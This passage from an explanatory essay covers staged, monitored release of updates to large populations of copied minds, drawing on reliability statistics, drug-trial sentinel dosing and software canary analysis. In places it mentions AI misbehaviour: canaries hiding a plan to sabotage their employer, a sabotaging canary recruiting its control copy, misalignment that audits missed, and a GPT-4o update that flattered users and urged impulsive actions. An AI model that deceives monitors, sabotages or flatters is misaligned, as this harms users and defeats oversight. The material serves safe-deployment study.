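Bishop and colleagues turned this theorem into a method for planning a release, which they call confidence bootstrapping. The operator chooses an acceptable chance of an accident and calculates how much more the system can operate while the risk stays below that level. This amount, called the confidence horizon, grows with every period without an accident.

Their example is a new type of driverless car. Before road tests begin, the developers are 80% sure that its accident rate is low enough to ignore in a short trial. They want at least a 90% chance that each new period will pass without an accident. With these figures, the horizon is three times the amount of past operation, so they can run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. After 13 car-months without an accident, the horizon is 39 car-months, or another 4.3 months for nine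 cars.

With the same figures, an operator could go from 1,000 copies to 4,000, then to 16,000, and reach a billion in ten steps. But the 90% applies to each step separately, and the guaranteed chance of reaching a billion without a reaction is only about 80%, which is the confidence the operator started with.

Rushby and colleagues think aircraft certification already works roughly like this, although they present the idea as a theory to test. A manufacturer might make 1,000 test flights, while a successful type may make hundreds of millions of flights over its lifetime. Airbus's A320 family had passed 62 million by 2014. If P₀ is above 90%, the prediction is well above P₀ only when past flights make up more than a tenth of the total. A thousand test flights can't support a prediction for the type's whole lifetime, but they may be enough to support one for a small fleet's first six months.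 The flights made in those months then become evidence for the next six, when more aircraft are flying.

Like the detection formula, the theorem assumes that copies react independently at a constant rate. It also requires that no reaction has occurred so far and that the next stage has the same mix of situations as the last. Bishop and colleagues warn, for example, against using summer driving to predict accidents in winter. Copies that learn and change jobs could easily break these conditions, and applying evidence to a changed context requires further assumptions, such as those in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026).

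Independence is especially hard to check. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system that runs several separately written programs and fails only if two of them fail together. If each program fails about once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if the true figure is once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would still probably show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. An operator who has two copies check each other's work at a power station could make the same mistake.

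A single reaction invalidates the argument, because it shows that the template isn't free of such reactions, and P₀ falls to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo count this as an advantage. When a supposedly fault-free product fails, people normally take it out of service and look for the fault, and the new version needs a new assessment. If the operator wants to continue after a mild reaction, it matters that the records distinguish between types of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that records without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously.

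It may also seem absurd to claim that a reaction is strictly impossible in something as complex as a mind. Bishop and colleagues have the same doubt about complex software, and suggest instead using the probability that the rate is below some very low threshold. The threshold has to be low enough for the size of the population. Among a billion copies, a rate of one in a trillion gives a 0.1% chance of at least one reaction, which hardly changes the calculation, but a rate of one in a billion gives a 63% chance.

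### Whether anyone can justify the prior

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make a strong argument against relying on prior confidence. They looked for prior beliefs that would let an observer conclude, after a program had run for 1,000 hours without failing, that it had an even chance of lasting another million. In one of their examples, the observer must have given the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test, so almost all of the final confidence came from the prior belief.

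Prior confidence could come from a record of similar products. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). An operator whose last ten updates caused no reactions anywhere in the population could start with 92% confidence in the next one, and an operator with fifty such updates could start with 98%. With no record, the formula gives 50%. The formula assumes that the new update is similar to the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity between programs, and measuring it looks at least as hard for experiences given to a mind.

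Careful people have badly misjudged the risk of failure. Bishop and colleagues mention that early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) adds the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where safety assessments proved badly wrong.

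Strigini (2025) shows that a small doubt about a safety analysis can account for almost all of the expected failure rate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the analysis is right and the failure rate is one in 10 million, and a 10% chance that it is wrong and the rate is one in 100. The average is about one in 1,000. After 1,000 canaries without a failure, the one-in-100 rate is so unlikely that the average falls to about one in seven million. But if the rate in the bad case were one in 10,000, the canaries would probably miss it and the average would barely change. A small trial is therefore much better at catching analyses that are wildly wrong than ones that are moderately wrong.

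Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe engineers they respect who think it infeasible to put probabilities on design faults. These engineers believe that demanding such figures wastes resources and is "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". They would prefer better methods of checking, without the numbers. Others cited the 1993 paper to defend the existing aviation rules, which asked developers to follow good practice and did not require a probability of software failure. Strigini (2023) observes that many experts and lay people are uneasy about expressing uncertainty about a probability as another probability.

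Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down. The two groups disagree about which practices make dangerous failures rare enough, and they can settle this only by comparing how likely such failures are under each practice. If the calculation shows little reason for confidence before release, Littlewood and Strigini consider that a benefit, because people ought to know. They also argue that good development practice is better evidence that a system has no faults than that its failure rate is below a particular number. This supports the use of P₀, but they complain that nobody collects the data that would show how large it should be, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

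This is a convincing case for stating the uncertainty as a probability, but it doesn't give an operator a reason to choose 90% over 50%. The worst-case method at least limits the guesswork to that one number. Assuming a full distribution of rates can be much worse. For example, an operator might give the template a 50% chance of being free of the reaction and, for the other 50%, treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After 1,000 clean canaries, this operator would be 99.9% sure that a billion copies would be clean. The uniform prior seems cautious because it implies that a harmful exposure would harm half of all copies on average, but it gives only a 0.1% chance to rates between zero and one in 1,000, which 1,000 canaries are likely to miss. With the same 50% starting point, the worst-case method guarantees only a 50% chance that the billion copies would be clean.

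## When copies react alike: how correlation changes the count

The detection formula, the rule of three and the stage sizes all assume that copies react independently. In the extreme case, 1,000 identical canaries receive identical inputs and a clean trial counts as one observation, so the upper bound on the reaction rate at 95% confidence is 95% instead of 0.3%.

### Repeating a test and changing it

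Scientists who experiment on computer models have the same problem. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, point out that many such models are deterministic, so running the code again with the same inputs gives an identical result. Repeating a run therefore can't show how much results vary by chance, as repeating a laboratory measurement does, and each run may take a lot of computing time. Sacks and colleagues design an experiment by choosing inputs that will help them predict the output for untried inputs. They estimate the uncertainty of each prediction by treating the unknown output as if a random process had produced it.

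An operator with deterministic copies should likewise count different situations instead of canaries. If 1,000 canaries meet 40 different error messages, with 25 canaries to each message and no other differences, the trial contains 40 observations. Giving every canary a different message would provide 1,000. The 3/n bound also requires the operator to draw the messages at random from those the population receives.

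Predicting the results for untried inputs is harder with minds, because it works best when similar inputs give similar outputs. An AI agent that wipes a hospital's records after one error message might handle an almost identical message well.

Few real copies would be fully deterministic. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and an em's hardware would have faults. *Chapter 10 Heteroskedasticity* notes that simulations with random elements are now common in fields such as biology and management. Repeat runs of such systems are useful because they show how often a copy reacts in a particular situation, but they provide no information about other situations.

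### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Between complete independence and identical behaviour, statisticians use the intraclass correlation, r, to measure how strongly members of a group react alike. Let p be the average reaction rate. If one member of a group has reacted, the chance that another member of the same group reacts is

p + r(1 − p).

When r is 0, the other member's chance of reacting is still p, so the first reaction makes no difference. When r is 1, the other member is certain to react. Even a small correlation can matter a lot when reactions are rare. For a reaction that affects one copy in 1,000, an r of 0.1 means that once one member has reacted, the other has about a 10% chance of reacting, which is 100 times the usual rate.

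To find out how much information a grouped sample carries, statisticians divide its size by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of canaries in each group. Suppose the operator picks ten jobs at random from the many that copies do, and takes 100 canaries from each. If r is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The effective sample size is 1,000/10.9, so the 1,000 canaries carry as much information as about 92 independent ones.

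| How the operator picks 1,000 canaries | Design effect if r = 0.1 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 1,000 jobs | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 from each of 100 jobs | 1.9 | 526 |
| 100 from each of 10 jobs | 10.9 | 92 |
| 1,000 from one job | 100.9 | 10 |

Adding canaries from the same ten jobs would hardly help, because even a million of them would have an effective sample size just under 100. The operator needs canaries from more jobs.

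Nobody appears to have measured r for copies of a mind. An operator could estimate it roughly from minor failures. Suppose 2% of canaries make some harmless mistake, but when one canary makes it, 12% of the others in its group do too, on average. Solving the formula above for r gives (0.12 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 0.1. Catastrophic reactions may have different causes, so their correlation could be quite different.

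The design effect describes how precisely a trial measures an average rate, but it is only a rough guide to the chance of a clean trial, which depends on how the reactions cluster. If the ten-job trial is clean, using 92 as the sample size gives an upper bound of 3.2%. A fuller model, the beta-binomial, gives about 1.3%. Both are much higher than the 0.3% the operator would calculate by assuming independence.

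### When all copies share one unknown rate

The beta-binomial model treats the reaction rate as uncertain. Each new exposure has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves covering the values from 0 to 1. Once the rate is fixed, canaries react independently. But the operator doesn't know the rate, so the reactions are correlated, and one reaction is a sign that others are more likely.

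If the average rate is p and the correlation is r, the two parameters of the beta distribution are

a = p(1 − r)/r and b = (1 − p)(1 − r)/r.

The chance that the first canary is fine is b/(a + b). If it is, the chance that the second is fine too rises to (b + 1)/(a + b + 1), and so on. Multiplying the first n of these fractions together gives the chance that n canaries are all fine.

The table applies this to exposures that harm one copy in 1,000 on average. It assumes 1,000 canaries with the same unknown rate of harm as the rest of the population.

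| Correlation | Chance that at least one canary reacts | Average reactions among one billion copies if the trial is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 50% | 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 21% | 90,000 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 9,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |

Correlation helps the operator by the measure in the last column, though the middle column makes it look disastrous. With a correlation of 1, one exposure in 1,000 makes every copy react, and the other 999 harm none. The 0.1% is the chance that the operator has picked a bad exposure. The first canary shows whether that has happened, because every other copy will react the same way.

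With a correlation of 0, every exposure has a rate of exactly one in 1,000, so a clean trial is luck and about a million of the one billion copies will still react. At correlations between 0 and 1, some exposures are more dangerous than others, and a clean trial is evidence that the one tested is among the safer ones. At a correlation of 0.01, about a fifth of exposures would cause no reaction even if all one billion copies were exposed.

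A low chance of seeing a reaction is therefore not always a weakness in the trial. However, the table assumes that whatever makes canaries react alike affects the rest of the population the same way.

### A defect that only some copies share

The dangerous case is a defect shared by a group that contains no canary. Suppose the billion copies do 10,000 jobs, with 100,000 copies in each, and an update would make every copy in one job react, or one in 10,000 overall. If the operator draws 1,000 canaries at random from the whole population, the chance of including an affected copy is 9.5%, the same as if the affected copies were scattered across jobs. If the operator instead takes 100 canaries from each of ten jobs, the chance is only 0.1%.

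An operator who knows which copies are likely to react alike can test one from each group. One canary from each of the 10,000 jobs would be certain to reveal this defect, while 10,000 canaries drawn at random would have only a 63% chance. But the groups have to reflect what triggers the reaction. If an update causes psychosis only in copies that remember a particular grief, sorting them by job may not help.

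Shared defects also affect staged release. With independent copies, the 95% upper bound on expected reactions when going from 1,000 exposed copies to 2,000 was about three. But if the additional 1,000 all come from a job that no canary did, they might all react. The operator could avoid most of this harm by first exposing one copy from the new job and waiting to see whether it reacts.

### Six volunteers in one morning

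A 2006 drug trial in London showed the danger of not waiting. The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody that directly stimulated T cells, which are part of the immune system. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to use it against diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes the trial, which was the drug's first in humans. On 13 March, six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo, in infusions that began ten minutes apart.

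Five of the six treated men developed severe headaches between 50 and 90 minutes after their infusions, and all six had back pain within 95 minutes. Their immune systems were releasing large amounts of inflammatory signalling molecules. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with lung and kidney damage. Two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16, but all six survived. Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that the dose was 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in monkeys.

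If the researchers had treated one man and waited two hours, they would almost certainly have spared the other five. The first infusion of the drug began at 8 a.m. and the sixth at 9 a.m., according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). Attarwala writes that the first volunteer was already showing effects when the last was due to receive the drug. The doctors' published timings are consistent with this, but the earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, so the warning could have come at most about ten minutes before the sixth infusion.

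The Royal Statistical Society concluded that treating six people at once was clearly unnecessary for assessing safety. It could think of no compelling reason to do so apart from speed, cost, convenience and less variable measurements of drug levels. It recommended a "proper interval" between people, long enough for problems to emerge before the next person receives the drug. In this trial, a private laboratory elsewhere analysed the blood samples, so the results were not available as the emergency developed. The interval therefore also has to be long enough for test results to arrive.

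All six volunteers given the drug fell ill, and neither of the two given the placebo did. A standard statistical test of this result gives a P-value of 0.036, meaning that if the drug had no effect, chance alone would produce a split that extreme about 3.6% of the time. This falls far short of the certainty that everyone felt. The Royal Statistical Society attributes the difference to two facts that the test ignores. Such an illness is almost impossible after a placebo, and it began very soon after the infusions. Both facts would also have applied to a single sick volunteer, so even one case would have been stronger evidence than it might seem.

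In general, a single canary can reliably reveal only a very common reaction. The six cases give 95% confidence that the drug would harm at least 61% of similar people at that dose. At exactly that rate, one volunteer would have had a 61% chance of revealing the harm, and two would have had an 85% chance.

After the trial, the British government asked an expert group led by Gordon Duff to investigate. The group made 22 recommendations for first human trials (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). For new and potentially higher-risk drugs, it recommended giving the first dose to one person and waiting long enough for any adverse reaction to develop (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*).

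The European Medicines Agency now expects sentinel dosing in every group of volunteers in an early trial. One person receives the drug first, or one receives the drug and another a placebo. Researchers then watch them for a set period and review all the data before treating anyone else in the group. They can depart from this if they give a clear scientific reason. The agency issued its original guideline after the TGN1412 trial and revised it after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*.

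For example, a trial of the antifungal drug fosmanogepix in 2018 and 2019 had groups of eight, like TeGenero's trial, with six people on the drug and two on placebo. But *Pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability of fosmanogepix IV to oral switch* reports that in each of the first two groups, one person on the drug and one on placebo were dosed for seven days before the other six started.

For the same reason, an operator shouldn't expose all 1,000 canaries at once. If every copy shares a defect from the template, exposing them all would cause 1,000 catastrophes when one canary could have revealed the defect. Exposing one canary, then ten, then the remaining 989 adds only two waiting periods. The power to detect rare reactions doesn't change, because the total is still 1,000.

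Waiting helps only if it lasts longer than the reaction takes to appear. Attarwala also describes the trials of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. In a pilot study, 43 patients took the drug for two or four weeks and showed no initial sign of liver damage. In the thirteenth week of a later trial, one patient suddenly developed severe liver problems. The researchers took every patient off the drug, but seven more became severely ill. Five of them died, and the other two survived only after liver transplants.

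### Two explanations for a long clean record

Suppose the operator has exposed 100,000 copies over several stages without a reaction. If copies react independently, this is strong evidence that the reaction rate is low. If they tend to react alike, it may be much weaker evidence, and the operator usually can't be sure which is true.

Salako and Zhao (2022) studied this problem for safety software in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. In their model, every test has the same overall chance x of failing, and a failure has a chance λ of being followed by another failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent, and the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the chance that they are all clean is 1 − x, however many there are. With a failure rate of one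 in 10,000, that chance is 0.9999 for ten tests or ten million.

A simplified version of their calculation shows how this affects an operator's confidence. Before the trial, the operator sees a 70% chance that the reaction rate is one in 100,000, which would be acceptable, and a 30% chance that it is one in 10,000, which would not. In the second column of the table, the operator is certain that canaries react independently. In the third, 5 of the 30 percentage points are for the possibility that the rate is one in 10,000 and all canaries react alike. The last column is the same as the third, except that the acceptable rate is exactly zero.

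| Canaries exposed without a reaction | Confidence in an acceptable rate, no doubt about independence | With 5% doubt | With 5% doubt, if the acceptable rate is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 82% | 83% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 84% | 93% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 41% | 93% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 93% |

In the third column, confidence rises and then falls, even though every canary is clean. The early results are evidence against a rate of one in 10,000 with independent reactions, and by 40,000 canaries the operator has nearly ruled that out. As the clean record grows, it becomes unlikely even at the acceptable rate of one in 100,000. At that rate, a million independent canaries have only about a one-in-22,000 chance of all being clean. If all canaries react alike, the chance is still 0.9999, so identical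 reactions become by far the better explanation.

Salako and Zhao found the same pattern with more realistic starting beliefs. They considered three assessors who began between 60% and 83% confident that a system's failure rate was no worse than one in 10,000. Each also gave a 5% chance that successive tests were positively correlated. As clean tests accumulated, the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. It stayed close to the ordinary calculation for longer when the assessor started more confident.

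Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can matter. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a system that passes 100,000 tests without failing. An assessor who is certain the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. With a 0.35% doubt about independence, the bound rises to about one in ten. A 99% claim allows only a 1% chance of being wrong, and the clean tests are almost no evidence against perfect correlation. As they make the other explanations less likely, the probability of perfect correlation grows until it reaches that 1%.

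The result is different if the system might have no faults. Salako and Zhao give the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system that an assessor is 70% confident is fault-free. A fault-free system would pass any number of tests, and a perfectly correlated system is almost as likely to produce a long clean record. Eventually these are the only two explanations left, and more clean tests can't distinguish between them. This is why the last column of the table stops at 93%, which is 70/(70 + 5).

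These results are deliberately pessimistic because Salako and Zhao look for the least favourable beliefs that the assessor's evidence doesn't rule out. An operator who thought much lower rates were likely would lose confidence more slowly. Their model also links each test only to the one before it, whereas copies are more likely to be linked through a shared template or job. The doubt makes almost no difference in a trial of 1,000 canaries, but it becomes important later, when the operator relies on tens or hundreds of thousands of clean copies.

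Perfect correlation was reassuring in the beta-binomial table, but it is bad news here because the link covers only the canaries. If it covered the whole population, a clean record would mean that nobody was going to react. Salako and Zhao mention that this can happen when the tests are all unusually easy or when the method for recognising failures is faulty. Canaries tested in a quiet office would be an example of the first, and canaries that hide a plan to sabotage their employer would be an example of the second.

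A few failures can help to separate the explanations. If canaries were perfectly correlated, either all of them would react or none would, so one reaction among many clean canaries rules out perfect correlation. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then approach certainty as further clean tests accumulate, though each failure greatly increases the number of tests needed. Consecutive failures require even more testing than the same number of isolated ones.

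Ordinary mistakes could provide some of the same information as a catastrophic reaction, which no operator would want. If canaries make minor errors at different times, and about as often as copies elsewhere, they are probably not all in the same easy situation. Otherwise, the operator needs evidence from outside the clean record. Salako and Zhao say that an assessor has to rule out the pessimistic explanations directly. For canaries, that means comparing their situations with the population's and checking that the people watching them can recognise a reaction that is known to have happened.

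## Telling a reaction from ordinary failures: controls, metrics and stopping rules

The detection formula treats every catastrophe among the canaries as a reaction to the exposure, but copies also fail for other reasons. Suppose the background rate is one in 1,000, meaning that one copy in 1,000 would have a breakdown during the trial period even without the exposure. About 63% of trials with 1,000 canaries will then include at least one breakdown even if the exposure is harmless. Cancelling after any breakdown would therefore reject most harmless exposures, but dismissing breakdowns as normal may miss a real reaction.

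### Comparing two groups

The usual solution is to compare the canaries with control copies, which don't get the exposure but otherwise live under the same conditions. If the failure rate is p₁ among the controls and p₂ among the canaries, the number of copies needed in each group is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The false alarm rate the operator will accept determines z₁, which is 1.96 for a 5% rate. The power determines z₂, which is 0.84 for 80% power, so (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85. The part in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance.

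If an exposure doubles the breakdown rate from 1 to 2 in 1,000, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 copies in each group. With no background failures, 1,609 canaries would give the same 80% chance of detecting a 1-in-1,000 reaction.

| Background failure rate | Copies needed in each group to detect one extra failure per 1,000 (80% power) |
|---|---|
| None | 1,609 canaries, no controls |
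| 1 in 10,000 | 9,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 163,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.4 million |

It therefore helps to define the reaction narrowly. Copies at a power station may often make mistakes but almost never sabotage the plant, so a few extra cases of sabotage are much easier to detect than a few extra mistakes.

If one in 1,000 copies breaks down even without a reaction, an operator with 1,000 canaries and 1,000 controls has an 80% chance of detecting a reaction only if it raises the rate to about ten in 1,000. Among a billion copies, that would mean about nine million extra breakdowns.

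Controls are plentiful because nearly a billion copies are still unexposed. If millions of them gave the operator an almost exact background rate, about 12,000 canaries could detect a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000. But the canaries and controls need to run over the same period. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for software engineers, calls it risky to compare a system before and after a change, because something else may have changed too. If terrible news breaks during the trial, for example, the operator may blame the update for breakdowns the news caused.

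### A control copy for every canary

Copying allows a closer comparison than any drug trial. The operator can save a copy's state, start two copies from it and expose only one. If an old grief has already brought the original close to a breakdown, it affects the canary and its control equally.

Only pairs in which one copy fails and the other doesn't can provide evidence that the exposure is harmful. If the exposure is harmless, the failed copy is as likely to be the control as the canary. Six such pairs, with the canary failing in every one, would be fairly strong evidence of harm, because six coin tosses all land the same way only about 3% of the time. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.

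The number of pairs needed is about 7.85 times the proportion of pairs in which only one copy fails, divided by the square of the difference in failure rates. The table again uses a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000.

| How many background failures strike both copies in a pair | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| None | 23,500 |
| Half | 15,700 |
| Nine in ten | 9,400 |
| All | 7,850 |
| All, and the operator knows this for certain | 1,609 |

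The last row applies if the copies are deterministic and receive identical inputs apart from the exposure. A single pair in which only the canary fails then proves that the exposure caused the failure, so the trial needs no more canaries than it would if there were no background failures.

The two copies don't stay matched for long. The canary answers one email differently and gets a different reply, and within days the copies have had different conversations. Hardware faults and random choices can make them diverge even sooner. As each copy has its own accidents, fewer background failures affect both, and the number of pairs needed rises towards 23,500. Pairing is therefore most useful for reactions that appear quickly. For a psychosis that takes eight months to develop, it still controls for the grief that both copies started with, but not for what happened to each of them afterwards.

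An exposure can also cause a difference that has little to do with its content. Suppose an update delays a canary's reply by one second, so that it misses a call, ends up in a different job and has a breakdown there. Any trivial delay could have done the same. To measure this effect, the operator can give a third copy a harmless change, or run pairs of control copies and count how often only one fails. Software engineers call a comparison between two groups running the same version an A/A test. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, used such tests at Uber to measure how often their monitoring system raised false alarms.

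Pairing a canary with a control is difficult in some jobs. For example, two copies can't both run the same power station. The control could work from a recording of the canary's inputs, but once it acts differently from the canary, the recorded inputs no longer reflect the effects of its actions.

Saved states are also useful after a failure. If a canary breaks down, the operator can go back to the state it was in before the exposure, start ten copies and expose five of them. If all five exposed copies break down and none of the others do, chance alone would produce a split that extreme less than 1% of the time. The result applies only to that saved state, but it could settle whether the first breakdown was a reaction. If the copies are people, though, the operator would be deliberately causing more breakdowns to find out.

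### How software teams automate the comparison

Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe a system, CAS, that Google used to check hundreds of thousands of changes a day. A typical check goes as follows:

1. A rollout tool installs the new version on a small part of a service. This part is the canary group.
2. The tool chooses a control group from the rest of the service, which still runs the old version.
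3. The tool tells CAS which processes or machines are in each group and which period to compare.
4. CAS collects measurements from both groups and runs a set of checks, such as whether the canaries crash significantly more often than the controls.
5. If any check fails, the verdict is FAIL. Otherwise it is PASS.
6. The tool extends the release, reverses it or alerts a person.

CAS needs at least five minutes of data. Its designers left probabilities out of its verdicts so that the rollout tool wouldn't need its own rule for deciding when a result is bad enough to act on.

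The control group has to be comparable to the canaries. A program that has just restarted can behave differently from one that has been running for weeks, and CAS's model of normal behavior accounts for this. A more direct solution is to restart some machines with the old version when the canaries start, and use them as the baseline. Similarly, an operator who has to pause canary minds for an hour to install an update should pause the controls for an hour too. Otherwise, distress about the missing hour could look like a reaction to the update.

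CAS tests only whether the canaries are doing worse than the controls, so it can pass a new version when both groups are doing badly. Google warns that a bad canary can also harm the control group. For example, a canary that turns to sabotage at a power station might persuade its control copy to join in, and the comparison would then show no difference between the groups.

CAS also learns which failed checks are typical of a service and ignores them. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that if engineers keep retrying a release that CAS has rejected, CAS eventually accepts the dangerous behaviour as normal. Retrying is dangerous even without such learning. If an exposure harms one copy in 1,000 and there are no background failures, 37% of trials with 1,000 canaries will show no harm. An operator who runs up to five trials and accepts the first clean one has a 90% chance of approving the exposure.

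Automated comparison prevents only some failures. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users.

### Checking early and often

Stopping a trial as soon as the canaries look worse than the controls makes false alarms more likely. An ordinary statistical test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the operator uses it once, at a planned sample size. Even when the exposure is harmless, the difference between the groups drifts up and down by chance, so an operator who checks repeatedly and stops at the first alarming result is likely to catch it at an unusually high point.

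Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that Netflix developers were repeatedly checking results in the company's earlier canary system, Kayenta. The researchers simulated 100 trials with two identical groups, checking after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two standard tests, set at the 5% level, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the trials. Their sequential test, which allows for repeated checks, raised none.

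The sequential test draws an uncertainty band around each group's results. An ordinary 95% band has at least a 95% chance of containing the true distribution at one sample size chosen in advance. The sequential band is wider, so that it has at least a 95% chance of containing the true distribution at all sample sizes at once. Developers can therefore check after every observation and stop as soon as the two groups' bands separate. With 1,000 observations, the ordinary band extends about 4.3 percentage points either side of the estimate, and the sequential band about 8.7.

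The method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level the developer chooses. A second rule ends the trial once the developer can be confident that any remaining difference is too small to matter. Without this rule, the trial of a harmless release could run forever. In one case at Netflix, the test took about 65 seconds to detect a longer delay before videos started. In another, it took 11 seconds to find a bug that stopped videos from playing. The earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

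Such speed is possible when a fault is common and traffic is heavy. If an exposure affected only one copy in 1,000, these bands would not separate until each group had about 34 million copies. A sequential test that looks only at the failure rate needs far fewer. Zhao and colleagues' formula for such a test gives about 37,800 copies in each group to detect a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000 with 80% power, about 60% more than the 23,500 for a single planned test. Only the less lucky trials need the extra copies, and on average the test would detect the rise after about 23,300.

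Their system at Uber uses the same formula to decide how quickly to release a feature. Developers choose the smallest deterioration they want to detect, the statistical power and a deadline. The system calculates how many users it needs and expands the release towards that number, with a limit on each stage. It runs a sequential test throughout. If the feature already looks worse than the chosen minimum, the system needs fewer users to confirm the problem and exposes fewer.

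If a release causes a deterioration of the chosen size, this process has a known chance of raising an alarm. Smaller deteriorations may go undetected, and Zhao and colleagues stress that the absence of an alarm does not show that a feature is flawless. In one test, they took real data on a measure that averaged 70% and artificially changed it by about 5%. The system detected the change in 99% of 200 runs and raised false alarms in 1.5% of runs without a change. It needed about 9,300 observations on average, which is feasible only because the measured outcome was so common.

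Two of their precautions would also help with copies. First, they adjusted for repeated use of an app by the same person, because treating each use as independent produced too many false alarms. Likewise, 100 mistakes by one canary are much weaker evidence than one mistake by each of 100 canaries. Second, they kept the canary and control groups the same size at every stage. If most canaries joined on a bad day and most controls on a good one, the combined figures could make a harmless exposure look dangerous.

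Netflix wanted few false alarms because developers stop trusting a system that keeps reporting faults that don't exist. An operator looking for catastrophic reactions has more reason to fear missing one. It would be sensible to pause after the first unexplained breakdown and compare the canary with its control copy, even if most pauses turn out to be unnecessary, because a day's delay does much less harm than a million breakdowns.

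### Choosing what to measure

Watching more metrics increases the chance that one of them will reveal a reaction, but also the chance of a false alarm. If an operator tests 50 independent metrics at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Under a rule like CAS's, where a single failed check fails the release, almost every harmless exposure would fail. If the metrics were correlated, fewer harmless exposures would usually fail.

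The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of metrics, which for 50 metrics means testing each at the 0.1% level. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, even if the metrics are correlated. However, detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000 then takes about 51,000 copies per group instead of 23,500. Google suggests ranking metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and using perhaps no more than a dozen. The correction is still necessary with fewer metrics, because 12 independent metrics tested at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm 46% of the time.

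Average wellbeing can rise even when one copy has a catastrophic reaction. If an update raises the wellbeing of 999 copies by one point on a 100-point scale, and the thousandth becomes psychotic and drops by 80 points, the average still rises by about 0.9 points. Lindon and colleagues compare whole distributions for a similar reason. Two versions of Netflix's software can have the same average delay even though one makes a few people wait far longer, and those people may already have slow connections and be close to giving up on the service.

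Some faults appear only when many copies are exposed. Google notes that performance problems typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary release at a quiet time of day can miss them. For example, an update might make each copy consult the same medical database slightly more often. A thousand canaries would cause no trouble, but a billion copies might overload the database and leave every hospital without it. A small trial would not reveal this, even with a larger control group or better pairing.

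The metrics also have to cover the right behaviour. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for those behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

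The update had passed a test with a small number of users. They seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred and how they used the model. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

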